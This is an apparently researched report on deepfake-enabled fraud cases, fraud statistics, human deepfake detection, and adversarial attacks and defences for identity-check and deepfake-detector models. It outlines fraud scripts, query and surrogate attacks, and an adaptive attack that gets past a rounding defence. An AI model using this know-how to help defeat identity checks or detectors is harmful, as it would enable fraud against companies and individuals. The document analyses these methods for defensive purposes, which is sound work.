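The fake meeting was a recording, so the impostors could not answer questions. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators from June 2024, they avoided questions by giving the employee the instruction, ending the meeting on a pretext, and sending the remaining payment details by instant message. The deepfake therefore only had to convince the employee of the impostors' identities. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

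Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in a World Economic Forum interview, *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). After the fraud, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes and the result was not very convincing, but a fraudster could have spent longer.

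The video only had to convince the employee, and no account of the case mentions a model that the fraudsters had to deceive. The company's email system may have screened the first message with a spam filter, which is a classifier, but nobody has reported that the fraudsters attacked one.

In a smaller case in May 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a finance chief in the UK. The employee then spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with the impostor, who asked for almost HK$4 million. Police believe this video was also altered footage from the internet.

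### Fideuram, 2026

Of the three cases, the one with the largest single loss has the least official confirmation. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), fraudsters took €95 million in February 2026 from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The newspaper Corriere della Sera reported the story first. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (Riccio, 2026) and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) largely retell its account, so they add detail but little independent support.

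The fraud began with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman, apparently from Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad and gave technical reasons for sending them through Fideuram's treasury. The chairman then took a phone call and thought he recognised the voice of a lawyer he knew, a senior partner at an international law firm. The sources describe the voice as an AI copy. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and Fideuram's finance director made the payments on the chairman's instructions.

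The fraudsters apparently impersonated the chief executive only in text and used the cloned voice for the person who confirmed the request. The voice may have been more effective there, because a familiar voice on the phone can remove doubts raised by an unexpected message.

Most of the money went to accounts in China and Hong Kong. After an alert from Fideuram's internal controls, a Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million, and Italian and Portuguese authorities froze another €13 million. The fraudsters converted at least €36 million into cryptocurrency, and that money is missing. These amounts total about €89 million, and the reports do not explain the other €6 million. Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national, whose name may be fictitious according to Sky TG24. They are not investigating the chairman.

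The fraudsters deceived the chairman, and the finance director trusted him. As far as the reports show, they did not deceive a model here either. Riccio writes that they did not have to break into any computer system, and none of the accounts describes a voice check or deepfake detector on the call.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of a similar fraud against companies around the world. The men were arrested in Spain and the UK between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. The department changed its wording after an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO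 deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars.

Prosecutors say that a group used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers, taking more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. No court has yet tested the allegations. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, followed by a phone or video call in which the group imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, for payment instructions.

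Secrecy was apparently part of the script. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that one employee at a New York investment firm was told the deal required a nondisclosure agreement. Investigators also attribute to one defendant a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with language to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. A good script may matter more than a good voice clone when the caller poses as a lawyer, because most employees have never heard the lawyer speak. The indictment nevertheless alleges that the group used AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives.

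ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the losses of six victims, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. They lost about $32 million in total, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, only about two dozen of the thousands of companies that the group targeted paid. The number is higher if prosecutors chose the largest losses as examples, but most of the targets probably did not pay.

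The published accounts of the indictment describe the use of AI to deceive employees. They mention no attack on a model, although some of the alleged victims were banks and technology companies that may well use fraud-detection models.

### Calls to relatives

Family-emergency scams use the same method against families. A caller who sounds like a child or grandchild claims to have had an accident or been arrested, and begs the victim not to tell anyone. A second caller may pose as a lawyer or police officer and explain how to pay. Scammers ran this fraud for years without voice cloning, helped by crying and bad phone lines, so a victim's belief that they recognized the voice is weak evidence that it was cloned.

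Wealthy people can face more elaborate schemes. In 2025, fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister and asked the businessman Massimo Moratti for money to free two nonexistent hostages. Reuters reports that Moratti transferred nearly €1 million and later got it back.

### Whether people can tell

Experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. According to a summary by the company Ceartas, the 86,155 participants had an overall accuracy of 55%, with 57% for video, 62% for audio and 53% for images. Guessing gives 50% when half of the items are fake, and an earlier version of the paper was titled *As good as chance*. The average covers fakes of very different quality, including some from outdated generators, so it may overstate how well people recognise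 current deepfakes.

Training improves people's detection of deepfakes only somewhat. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments designed to improve detection of deepfake faces, but advise caution about what that figure means in practice. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, also found mixed results from such attempts.

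For fraud by phone, the most relevant experiment is the one by Barrington and colleagues. They cloned the voices of 220 people with the $5 service and recruited 604 listeners, whom they split between two tasks. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether both came from the same person. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for:

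- 100% of pairs in which one real person spoke in both clips;
- 83.3% of pairs with a real person and that person's clone;
- 11.1% of pairs with two real people who had similar voices.

The last figure shows that listeners did not just say "same person" every time. They could tell similar people apart, but they usually could not tell a person from a clone.

In the second task, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Similar earlier studies found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but they used less advanced voice generators. An employee with the same error rates as these listeners would miss about four in ten clones and suspect about a third of genuine callers.

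The first task is closer to a real fraud, because a victim who has doubts normally wonders whether the caller is the boss, not whether the voice is synthetic. But neither accuracy figure measures how often a fraudulent call would succeed, because the listeners had some advantages over a victim. They heard clean recordings instead of a phone line, were under no pressure to obey anyone, and in the second task knew that some voices were fake.

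In other ways the test was harder than a real call. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judging single clips were more accurate with longer ones. On a real call, the victim can also ask questions. Above all, the listeners did not know the speakers, whereas an employee may have heard the chief executive many times.

Knowing a person's voice does not seem to be enough protection against deepfakes. In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, participants learned to recognise four real speakers with about 97% accuracy on average, but still accepted some deepfakes of those speakers as the real person. Fideuram's chairman made the same mistake with a lawyer he knew.

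### Controls that do not depend on recognising a fake

Companies can check the request through a channel the fraudster does not control, rather than rely on employees to recognize a fake voice. The evidence for such controls comes mainly from individual cases, which tend to become public when the controls fail. Few of the targets in the New York case appear to have paid, which is some evidence that ordinary precautions work, but many may have ignored the email.

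The simplest control is a call-back, in which the employee ends the conversation, looks up the supposed requester's number in the company's own records, and calls it. This reaches the real person, however good the clone was. Hong Kong police give the public similar advice for when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or voice recording. The check works only if the number doesn't come from the message. An incoming call from the right number proves little, because callers can forge the number that appears on the screen.

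The impostor lawyer is dangerous because the conversation feels like a call-back. At Fideuram, the chairman received seemingly independent confirmation, but the fraudsters had placed the call. In the New York scheme, employees allegedly contacted the lawyer themselves, but at the fake executive's direction. According to *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024), a notice from the Judiciary Police in neighbouring Macau, the Arup fraud came to light only when the employee reached the real company, after the transfers.

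A video call does not reliably confirm who someone is. The Hong Kong police suggest asking the person on the screen to turn their head, or testing them with questions. These checks would have exposed the recording used in the Arup fraud, but an impostor using a live face swap can respond to them. In a US Department of Justice case, defendants allegedly kept a former employee on a telecommunications company's payroll for almost five years and collected the salary. When human resources asked for a video call with the employee, an impostor allegedly appeared with an AI-generated version of the employee's face.

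Requiring two people to approve a payment helps if they judge it separately. Suppose that each would accept a particular fake request 40% of the time. If their judgements are independent, both accept it with a probability of

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

but if the second person always follows the first, the probability stays at 40%. Fideuram's payments passed through two senior people, and the second acted on the first one's word. A second approver needs to contact the supposed requester separately, and needs the authority to refuse a chairman. The demand for secrecy is a direct attack on this control, so companies can make it a rule that no deal is too confidential for the second approver.

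Edelson reports that an employee of the New York investment firm had already authorised a transfer of $2.85 million when the operations department stopped it. Edelson does not explain what made the department suspicious, so the case is evidence for having a separate check but not for any particular kind.

Payment delays give people time to make these checks, and the cases offer indirect evidence that delays help. Fideuram's partners recovered about €53 million of the €95 million, mostly from money still in bank accounts, while the money already in cryptocurrency remains missing. A hold on large first payments to unfamiliar accounts might also have limited Arup's loss, because its employee made the 15 transfers over several days. But a delay achieves little if nobody uses it to ask the real finance chief. It also slows genuine deals, which is why fraudsters present their requests as urgent.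 In October 2024, the UK changed its law to let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

Reimbursement rules instead move the loss to firms that can prevent it. UK rules introduced the same month require banks to repay most individuals, very small businesses and small charities that lose money to scams through domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious payments and accounts. The rules could help someone deceived by a fake grandchild, but they would not have covered a company as large as Arup, which lost more than 200 times the £85,000 limit.

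## How much deepfake fraud there is, and whether adversarial examples play a part

Frauds as large as those against Arup and Fideuram make the news because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how common deepfake fraud is. Official statistics cover far more victims, but most of them do not record whether the fraudster used AI.

### The FBI's count

The most useful official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints from victims of online crime. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total). The FBI counted AI-related losses for the first time in this report, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes, so there is no earlier year for comparison.

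The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add these labels, but the definition does not require anyone to establish that the fraudster used AI. It would cover a complaint from a victim who only guessed that a voice was cloned, and probably one from a victim who put money into a fake AI trading program, but not one from a victim who never suspected that the voice was cloned. The label also covers scam messages written by chatbots, and the FBI does not count deepfakes separately.

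The table gives the AI-related figures for seven types of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
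| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says these fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims and to make videos in which celebrities or executives seem to endorse the investment. Only the videos are deepfakes, and the FBI does not say how much of the money each method brought in.

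Business email compromise is the category closest to the Arup fraud. It covers frauds that trick businesses into sending payments, including by phone or in virtual meetings. The average AI-related loss in this category was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the category as a whole. Fraudsters may use AI more for large thefts, or companies may find signs of AI more often in large thefts because they investigate them more thoroughly.

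The total of $30.3 million for this category is probably too low. Prosecutors in New York accuse one group of taking more than $129 million with AI impersonation in about 20 months. Many of its alleged victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI, but the comparison still suggests that the complaints leave out much of this fraud.

The FBI believes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. As evidence, it cites AI-related investment losses of $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses. This is weak evidence, because the difference could also arise if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

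Complaints are an even worse measure of how much fraud fools a model. If a criminal opens a bank account with a deepfake of an invented person, no real customer has been impersonated, so there is none to complain. If the deepfake shows a real person, that person may learn of the account months later and be unable to tell how the criminal passed the face check, because only the bank or its verification company has the video.

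### Other official sources

Other official sources give less detail about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2024, sorted by features such as type of scam and method of payment. UK Finance, a banking trade body that collects figures from its members, put fraud losses for the same year at £1.17 billion. Neither total has a separate count of deepfake cases. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes how criminals use AI but does not estimate losses from deepfakes.

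Banks report some suspected deepfakes to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which warned in November 2024 that these reports had increased. Many involved fraudulent identity documents meant to get past identity checks, according to Fatskills' *Deepfake KYC Fraud*, an exam guide that summarises the warning. Criminals who pass the checks can open accounts, then use them to collect money and move it on quickly.

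FinCEN's warning is better evidence of fraud against identity checks than consumer complaints are, because it draws on reports from the institutions that run the checks. But it gives no total for cases or losses, and banks can report only the fraud they notice. FinCEN asked banks to include a set phrase in reports of suspected deepfake fraud, so those reports could be counted, but a rise in the count could mean that banks had become better at spotting deepfakes.

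### The $40 billion projection

Articles about deepfakes often quote a figure of $40 billion. It comes from a 2024 projection by Deloitte's Center for Financial Services, which estimated that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach that level by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, or growth of about a third a year.

The starting figure is almost the same as the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so it can't be a measure of deepfake fraud. The $40 billion is therefore best read as a projection of fraud in general that assumes generative AI will make it grow quickly.

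Growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion over four years would pass through about

12.3 × (40 / 12.3)^(2/4) ≈ $22 billion

in 2025. The FBI's total for that year, $20.9 billion, was close to this. Its AI-related total was $0.9 billion, or about 4% of the projected level. Losses could therefore reach $40 billion on schedule even if deepfakes caused only a small part of them.

### A survey of suspected attacks

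Surveys of companies give much higher figures than crime reports do. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of more than 250 US security leaders by Pindrop, a company that sells protection against fake voices. In the previous 12 months, 74% had encountered a suspected deepfake attack. Of those, one in four reported losses of more than $1 million.

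If the sample was 250, about 185 respondents had encountered a suspected attack and about 46 had lost more than $1 million. Those 46 organisations would together have lost at least $46 million, which is more than the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in the whole United States.

Part of the difference comes from what Pindrop counted. Its losses include repairs and staff time spent on the response, so an organisation could report a large loss without having paid a fraudster anything. Palmer describes the $1 million both as the cost of a single incident and as a total, and these would differ considerably for an organisation with several incidents. Companies may also prefer not to report thefts to the FBI.

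The word "suspected" matters as well. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners took about a third of genuine voices for AI. Staff who are not listening for fakes will be suspicious much less often, but a large organisation handles many calls. Suppose that each organisation handles 1,000 sensitive calls a year and that staff wrongly suspect one genuine call in 740. The share of organisations with at least one suspected attack would be

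1 − (1 − 1/740)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

even if nobody had used a deepfake. Real attacks certainly occur, so this is not an estimate, but it illustrates how little the 74% says about their number. A confirmed incident would need stronger evidence, such as a recording that specialists had examined or a real executive who denied making the call.

### The search for computed perturbations

None of these figures distinguishes an ordinary deepfake from one with an added perturbation. Evidence about perturbations comes from incident databases, surveys of people who build AI systems, and studies of attacks on working detectors.

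In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also studied the phishing detector described earlier, which attackers had misled with simple edits. When the detector was uncertain about a page, it was usually just because the page was unlike anything in its training data.

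The phishing study could easily have missed the most successful attacks. The researchers examined pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, but a strong adversarial example makes a model confident in the wrong answer. The detector would have passed such a page as harmless, so no analyst would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious in a 2023 talk than in their paper's title, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

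Later papers have repeated the finding without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of concrete evidence that real attackers have used gradients to avoid detection, so it is not an independent source.

Attackers can also find perturbations without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that help. The edited phishing pages are also adversarial examples in the broad sense, so criminals do use them. But there is no documented fraud in which someone computed a perturbation against a face check, a voice check or a deepfake detector.

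Surveys of practitioners do not fill this gap. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real cases of evasion and poisoning. But a mask or an ordinary deepfake would count as evasion, so those cases need not have involved adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues' own survey of 271 practitioners was mainly about who could access a company's data and models. They found that researchers often assume too much access, including more queries than outsiders can usually make. This suggests that many published attacks would be hard to carry out, but not that nobody tries them. The participants were recruited mostly through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, so they may not be typical.

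### Crimes and exercises in MITRE's catalogue

EC-Council, a training company, writes that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains 57 "real-world" case studies. This total is not a count of crimes, because the catalogue includes iProov's injected face swap and MITRE's own physical attack on a face identification service, which were both authorised tests.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) now grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where "realised" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The grades do not show how many incidents there were. A broad technique such as evading a model could also be graded as realised because of deepfakes alone, without any adversarial examples.

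Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined individual cases, taken mainly from ATLAS, along with some well-known papers on supposedly practical attacks. They left out cases with no other detailed source and attacks that people had carried out entirely by hand. Eight cases remained:

| Origin of the case | Number | Examples |
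|---|---|---|
| Academic research | 3 | A printed patch on a hat that hinders face recognition; a sound that misleads a voice check |
| Weaknesses that researchers reported to the company | 3 | A malware detector misled by text from trusted files; a copied spam filter |
| Dispute between companies | 1 | Google's accusation that Microsoft copied its search results |
| Crime | 1 | The fraud against the Chinese tax platform |

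Of the eight selected cases, only the tax fraud was a crime, and it involved no known perturbation. The hat and the voice-check attack used computed perturbations, but both were academic work. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are, and the selection ended in 2023. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues listed the attacks on the malware detector and the spam filter, along with attacks on two detectors of malware's network activity. They described all four as demonstrations by researchers that had not led to real-world attacks.

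The OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026) describes a darknet seller whose product changes a user's face and voice in real time to pass identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency platforms. The description is an AI-generated summary and does not mention perturbations. It suggests that there is a market for good live deepfakes, though the seller has an incentive to exaggerate how well the product works.

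### Why criminals may not need perturbations

If easier methods already work, that would explain the lack of cases. Ordinary deepfakes passed most of the commercial face checks that Li and colleagues tested in 2022 and most of the age checks that Lavermicocca and colleagues tested in 2026. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the strategy that achieves their goal with the least money and effort, and that researchers rarely consider either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

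The decision can be written as a comparison. Let V be the value of passing a check, p the chance that an ordinary deepfake passes, q the chance with a perturbation, and c the extra cost of the perturbation. For a single attempt, the perturbation pays if

(q − p) · V > c

Suppose that an account is worth $2,000 to a fraudster, that an ordinary deepfake passes 40% of the time, and that a perturbation raises this to 60%. The perturbation is then worth up to $400. But a fraudster who can simply try again with another ordinary deepfake passes at least once with a probability of

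1 − 0.6² = 64%

and needs no knowledge of machine learning. This assumes that the two attempts are independent and that the bank does not lock the account after the first one.

Much the same reasoning applies to attacks that require full access to a model. Raff and colleagues note that the security failures that make these attacks likely often also make them unnecessary. For example, someone who breaks into a verification company to copy its face matcher may also be able to change the matcher's decisions.

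If this explanation is right, perturbations should become more attractive to attackers as checks improve. Against a check that stops 95% of ordinary deepfakes, a second attempt raises the chance of success only from 5% to about 10%, so an effective perturbation would be much more useful. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies strengthen only their other defences, and they consider banks especially at risk because the rewards are high.

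### Why successful perturbations may go unnoticed

The other explanation is that some criminals do use perturbations and nobody notices. When a perturbation works, the approval looks like any other, and a person who later watches the video may see nothing unusual. Companies that do find one have little reason to publish the details.

The absence of published cases limits how common such frauds can be, but only loosely. Suppose that each fraud involving a perturbation had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public. The chance of seeing no public case after 20 such frauds would be

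0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and after 60 it would be about 5%. At that rate of discovery, thousands of cases would be very unlikely to stay hidden, but a few dozen could. With a discovery rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 frauds would leave no public case 37% of the time. No one has measured the real rate.

The argument that criminals do not need perturbations is better supported, because many tests have found that unaltered deepfakes and simple edits get through. The argument is strongest for weak checks. The services most worth attacking are probably better defended, so the lack of cases against them is harder to interpret.

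### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from frauds that banks discovered by some means other than the model, such as an unpaid loan or a complaint from the person impersonated. Unlike the pages in the phishing study, this sample would include inputs that the model had confidently accepted. If the verification company had kept the original files, investigators could test them for perturbations.

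One test for an adversarial perturbation is to shift or slightly blur the image and run the model again. On the invented linear detector, a one-pixel shift removed almost all of a computed perturbation's effect. If a video's fake score jumps after such a change while the scores of ordinary deepfakes barely move, somebody has probably tuned the video to that model. The test would miss perturbations designed to survive distortions, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

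Logs could also help, since a long series of nearly identical submissions before a success would suggest a query attack. An attacker who worked on a surrogate model would leave no such series, and the evidence would be on the attacker's own computer. Police who seize one could look for copies of face matchers or detectors and for code that computes gradients through them. If they repeatedly found only face-swap software, virtual cameras and stolen photographs, that would support the view that criminals don't use perturbations.

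### Whether AI agents have changed the cost

Much of the evidence that attackers prefer simple methods dates from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much of the programming. An agent can now write attack code, adapt it to a particular image format and repeat an experiment many times with little supervision. This reduces the human effort, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider a significant part of an attack's cost.

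An agent may save a fraudster less work than it seems, because free code for the standard attacks existed long before agents did. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their own expertise and needed just 320 and 608 queries. An agent could supply some of that expertise to a fraudster who lacks it, but it can't make a bank allow more failed selfie attempts, reveal a hidden score or get a modified app past device attestation.

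Easier attacks would still matter where those limits are weak. In the earlier example, a fraudster who could add the perturbation with almost no effort would raise the chance of passing at least once in two attempts from 64% to 84%. None of the cases described here involves an agent that computed a perturbation for a fraud. If programming skill was the main obstacle, such cases should start to appear as agents spread. If they do not appear even where investigators test the stored files, it will be more likely that criminals had little use for perturbations.

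## Making models harder to fool

If computing perturbations becomes practical for fraudsters, the models in identity checks will have to withstand them. Adversarial training has the best record of any defence so far. Developers using it attack a model throughout its training and correct its mistakes.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training image's ordinary loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

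minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, so developers have to attack every image before the model learns from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a typical recipe for the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

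1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. With θ fixed, run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. With the resulting perturbations fixed, adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered images under their correct labels.
4. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones were tuned to the old θ.

With the attack, each training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also used 300 million generated images to train their best model, and the training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

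The linear deepfake detector from the earlier example shows why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. An attacker can move its score further when its weights are larger, so adversarial training favours small weights. Roughly, a pixel value is worth using only if its average differs by more than 2ε between fake and authentic images, because an attacker can move each kind of image ε towards the other. With ε = 8/255, the detector would have to ignore average differences of less than 16 brightness steps, including faint traces of synthesis that help it on unaltered images.

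*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one.

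### The best results and the remaining gap

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table gives the leaderboard's best result for CIFAR-10 and the best ImageNet result from the *RobustBench* software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
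|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with full access to the best robust model can still fool it on about 21% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The ImageNet result is for an attacker limited to changes half as large. The robust ImageNet model is more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images because it has a newer and larger architecture, but the best ordinary models reach 91% accuracy.

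These records may be out of date, since Bunzel found no model from after 2024 on the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large vision transformer that is missing from the ImageNet table. Its developers trained it on more than a billion images and report beating the previous record by 11.4 points.

Larger models and datasets may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images. Extrapolating from the results, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Both figures are uncertain because the extrapolation covers up to nine orders of magnitude, and better training methods could change them.

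People may not do better than 90% either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels, because the attack had changed what the tiny pictures seemed to show. This part of the gap comes from a flaw in the test, which does not apply to deepfake detectors because no perturbation can make a fake video authentic.

Robustness to small perturbations does not always extend to other changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog, while three robust networks correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a company would need to test that it doesn't make face checks worse in conditions that honest customers often encounter.

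### Randomized smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing can prove that stronger attacks would fail, for perturbations up to a certain size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

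Suppose that the classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority answer. Here length means Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 0 for 50% and 2.326 for 99%. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

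To prove this, they asked which possible classifier would lose the most votes when a perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to δ. It still gives the original answer with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since no classifier can do worse, the guarantee holds for any network.

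The guarantee covers far less than the usual test attack. With σ = 0.25 and a 99% majority, the two-class radius is

0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58

A change of 8/255 in all 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour image has length

8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

which is about 21 times as long. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.58 would change each value by less than half a brightness step. Extending the guarantee to 12.2 with the same majority would need σ ≈ 5.2, or noise more than five times the full brightness range. The guarantee does cover some changes that the usual test excludes, such as changing a single value by up to 148 brightness steps.

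On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images against any change within a radius of 0.5, using a model that classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, the best model had a guarantee for only 12% of images and classified 44% of unaltered images correctly.

*LipNeXt* (2026) points out two further limits. The probabilities are estimates, so a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and estimating them takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. *LipNeXt* instead uses a network with a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change with the input, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

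Smoothing seems particularly unsuitable for deepfake detectors. Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, is enough to hide most faint traces of synthesis.

### Cleaning, combining and rejecting inputs

Other defences avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. This model is usually a diffusion model, which adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise. DiffPure, an influential version, was originally reported to reach 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, not far below today's record.

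Purification cleans every input by passing it through a generator, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it or redirects its effect. This could cause problems for a deepfake detector, because authentic images might acquire traces of synthesis, while fakes might lose the traces that would have identified them.

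An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so an attacker needs a perturbation that fools enough of them at once. This helps less when the models share weaknesses, as deepfake detectors trained on similar data often do.

A third approach is to detect adversarial inputs and reject them. The system might use the blur test that investigators could apply to stored files, or a second classifier trained to recognise perturbations. The system does not have to work out the correct answer for an input it rejects, but it will also reject some honest users.

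### Attackers who know the defence

These defences can look strong against attackers who don't take them into account. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the perturbation to get through it.

Suppose the owner of the linear detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 brightness steps before computing the score. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so nearly all the slopes are zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker can compute the slopes as if there were no rounding. Moving each pixel value by 8 steps then pushes about half the values to the next multiple, 16 steps away. The score falls by about 4.72, as it did without the defence.

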